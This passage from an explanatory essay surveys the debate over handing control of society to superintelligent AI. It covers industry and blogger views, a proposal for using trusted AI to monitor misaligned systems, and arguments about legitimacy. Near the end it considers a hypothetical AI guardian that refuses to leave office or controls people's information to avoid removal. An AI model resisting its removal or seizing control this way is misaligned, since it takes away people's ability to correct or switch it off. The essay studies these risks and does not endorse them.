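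Alexandr Wang of Meta also opposed a handover, but acknowledged that it would be hard to avoid. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a post in which he writes that he can hardly imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. He wants the industry to leave its "default path", and says that Mark Zuckerberg has called on every company to spend most of its computing power on serving customers instead of on AI that improves itself. Meta has a commercial interest in this proposal, because Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models and may gain more from self-improvement.

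Dean Ball told Axios that handover was a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who holds this view likes it. People in this dispute often confuse expecting a handover with wanting one. Someone who thinks humans can't keep control of a superintelligence may try to make the handover safe without wanting it to happen.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the companies have no workable alternative to a handover. He writes that most of their leaders know people don't want one, but offer only vague talk of democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest. The best plan he discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use trustworthy AI to monitor other systems and stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that none became strong enough to endanger the world. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and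 Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one. An international inspectorate like the one Altman favours might do it, but none exists.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested why opposing AI rule in principle may not be enough to prevent it. He thinks organisations that bet on AI have done so well that others, whatever their original purpose, keep giving it more of their work. Thezvi concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids both handing over control and an outcome at least as bad. He hasn't proved that no better plan is possible, but a company that promises to keep humans in charge should be able to explain how it will do so.

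### Good outcomes, legitimacy and the ability to reverse a mistake

A government can treat people well without having any right to rule them, or have that right and still make terrible decisions. People may also need to reverse a choice that looked good and legitimate when they made it. Davidson's argument is mostly about outcomes and Amodei's is about legitimacy, so both could be right.

Amodei's argument is strongest for people who already live in a democracy, since they would lose the power to govern themselves. A dictator's subjects already lack that power, so for them the comparison with autocracy shows only that an AI usurper would have no better claim to rule than the dictator it replaced. If the AI closed the torture chambers, their lives would improve even though their government would still be illegitimate.

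A voluntary handover to an AI might be more legitimate than a coup, because citizens could approve it in a referendum. But voters have also chosen dictators, and a permanent decision would bind children who had no vote. *Obsolete* accepts that people might reasonably leave surgery to robots if they were much better at it, but objects to a few technologists making such choices permanently for everybody.

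Obsolete also applies Amodei's standard to Anthropic. It argues that if AI needs democratic approval, the public should first decide whether anyone may build a machine that could replace human labour. Amodei told CBS that elected governments might eventually oversee the technology jointly, but that arranging this would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as early as next year, so by his own estimates it may arrive before such oversight is in place.

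Trying an AI government is much less risky if people can dismiss it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* proposed an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, after which humanity could choose a different model or end the arrangement. Suppose an ordinary human government scores 50 on the scale used earlier, and an AI guardian has a 60 per cent chance of scoring 80 and a 40 per cent chance of eventually scoring 0. If the choice is permanent, the guardian's expected score is 48, slightly below the human government's. If people notice a bad guardian in time and return to human government, the expected score rises to 68.

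But a bad guardian is the least likely to leave. If every bad guardian refused to go, the expected score would fall back to 48, and the fixed term would have achieved nothing. People would need a way to remove the guardian without its consent. They would also have to recognise that it was bad, which would be difficult if it controlled their information.

Another commenter suggested using a reasonably intelligent, well-aligned AI that could not learn or change during its term, so that power could not corrupt it. Its main job would be to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. It would have to be strong enough to do that everywhere, including in countries whose rulers had never agreed to it, but weak enough for people to switch it off when its term ended.
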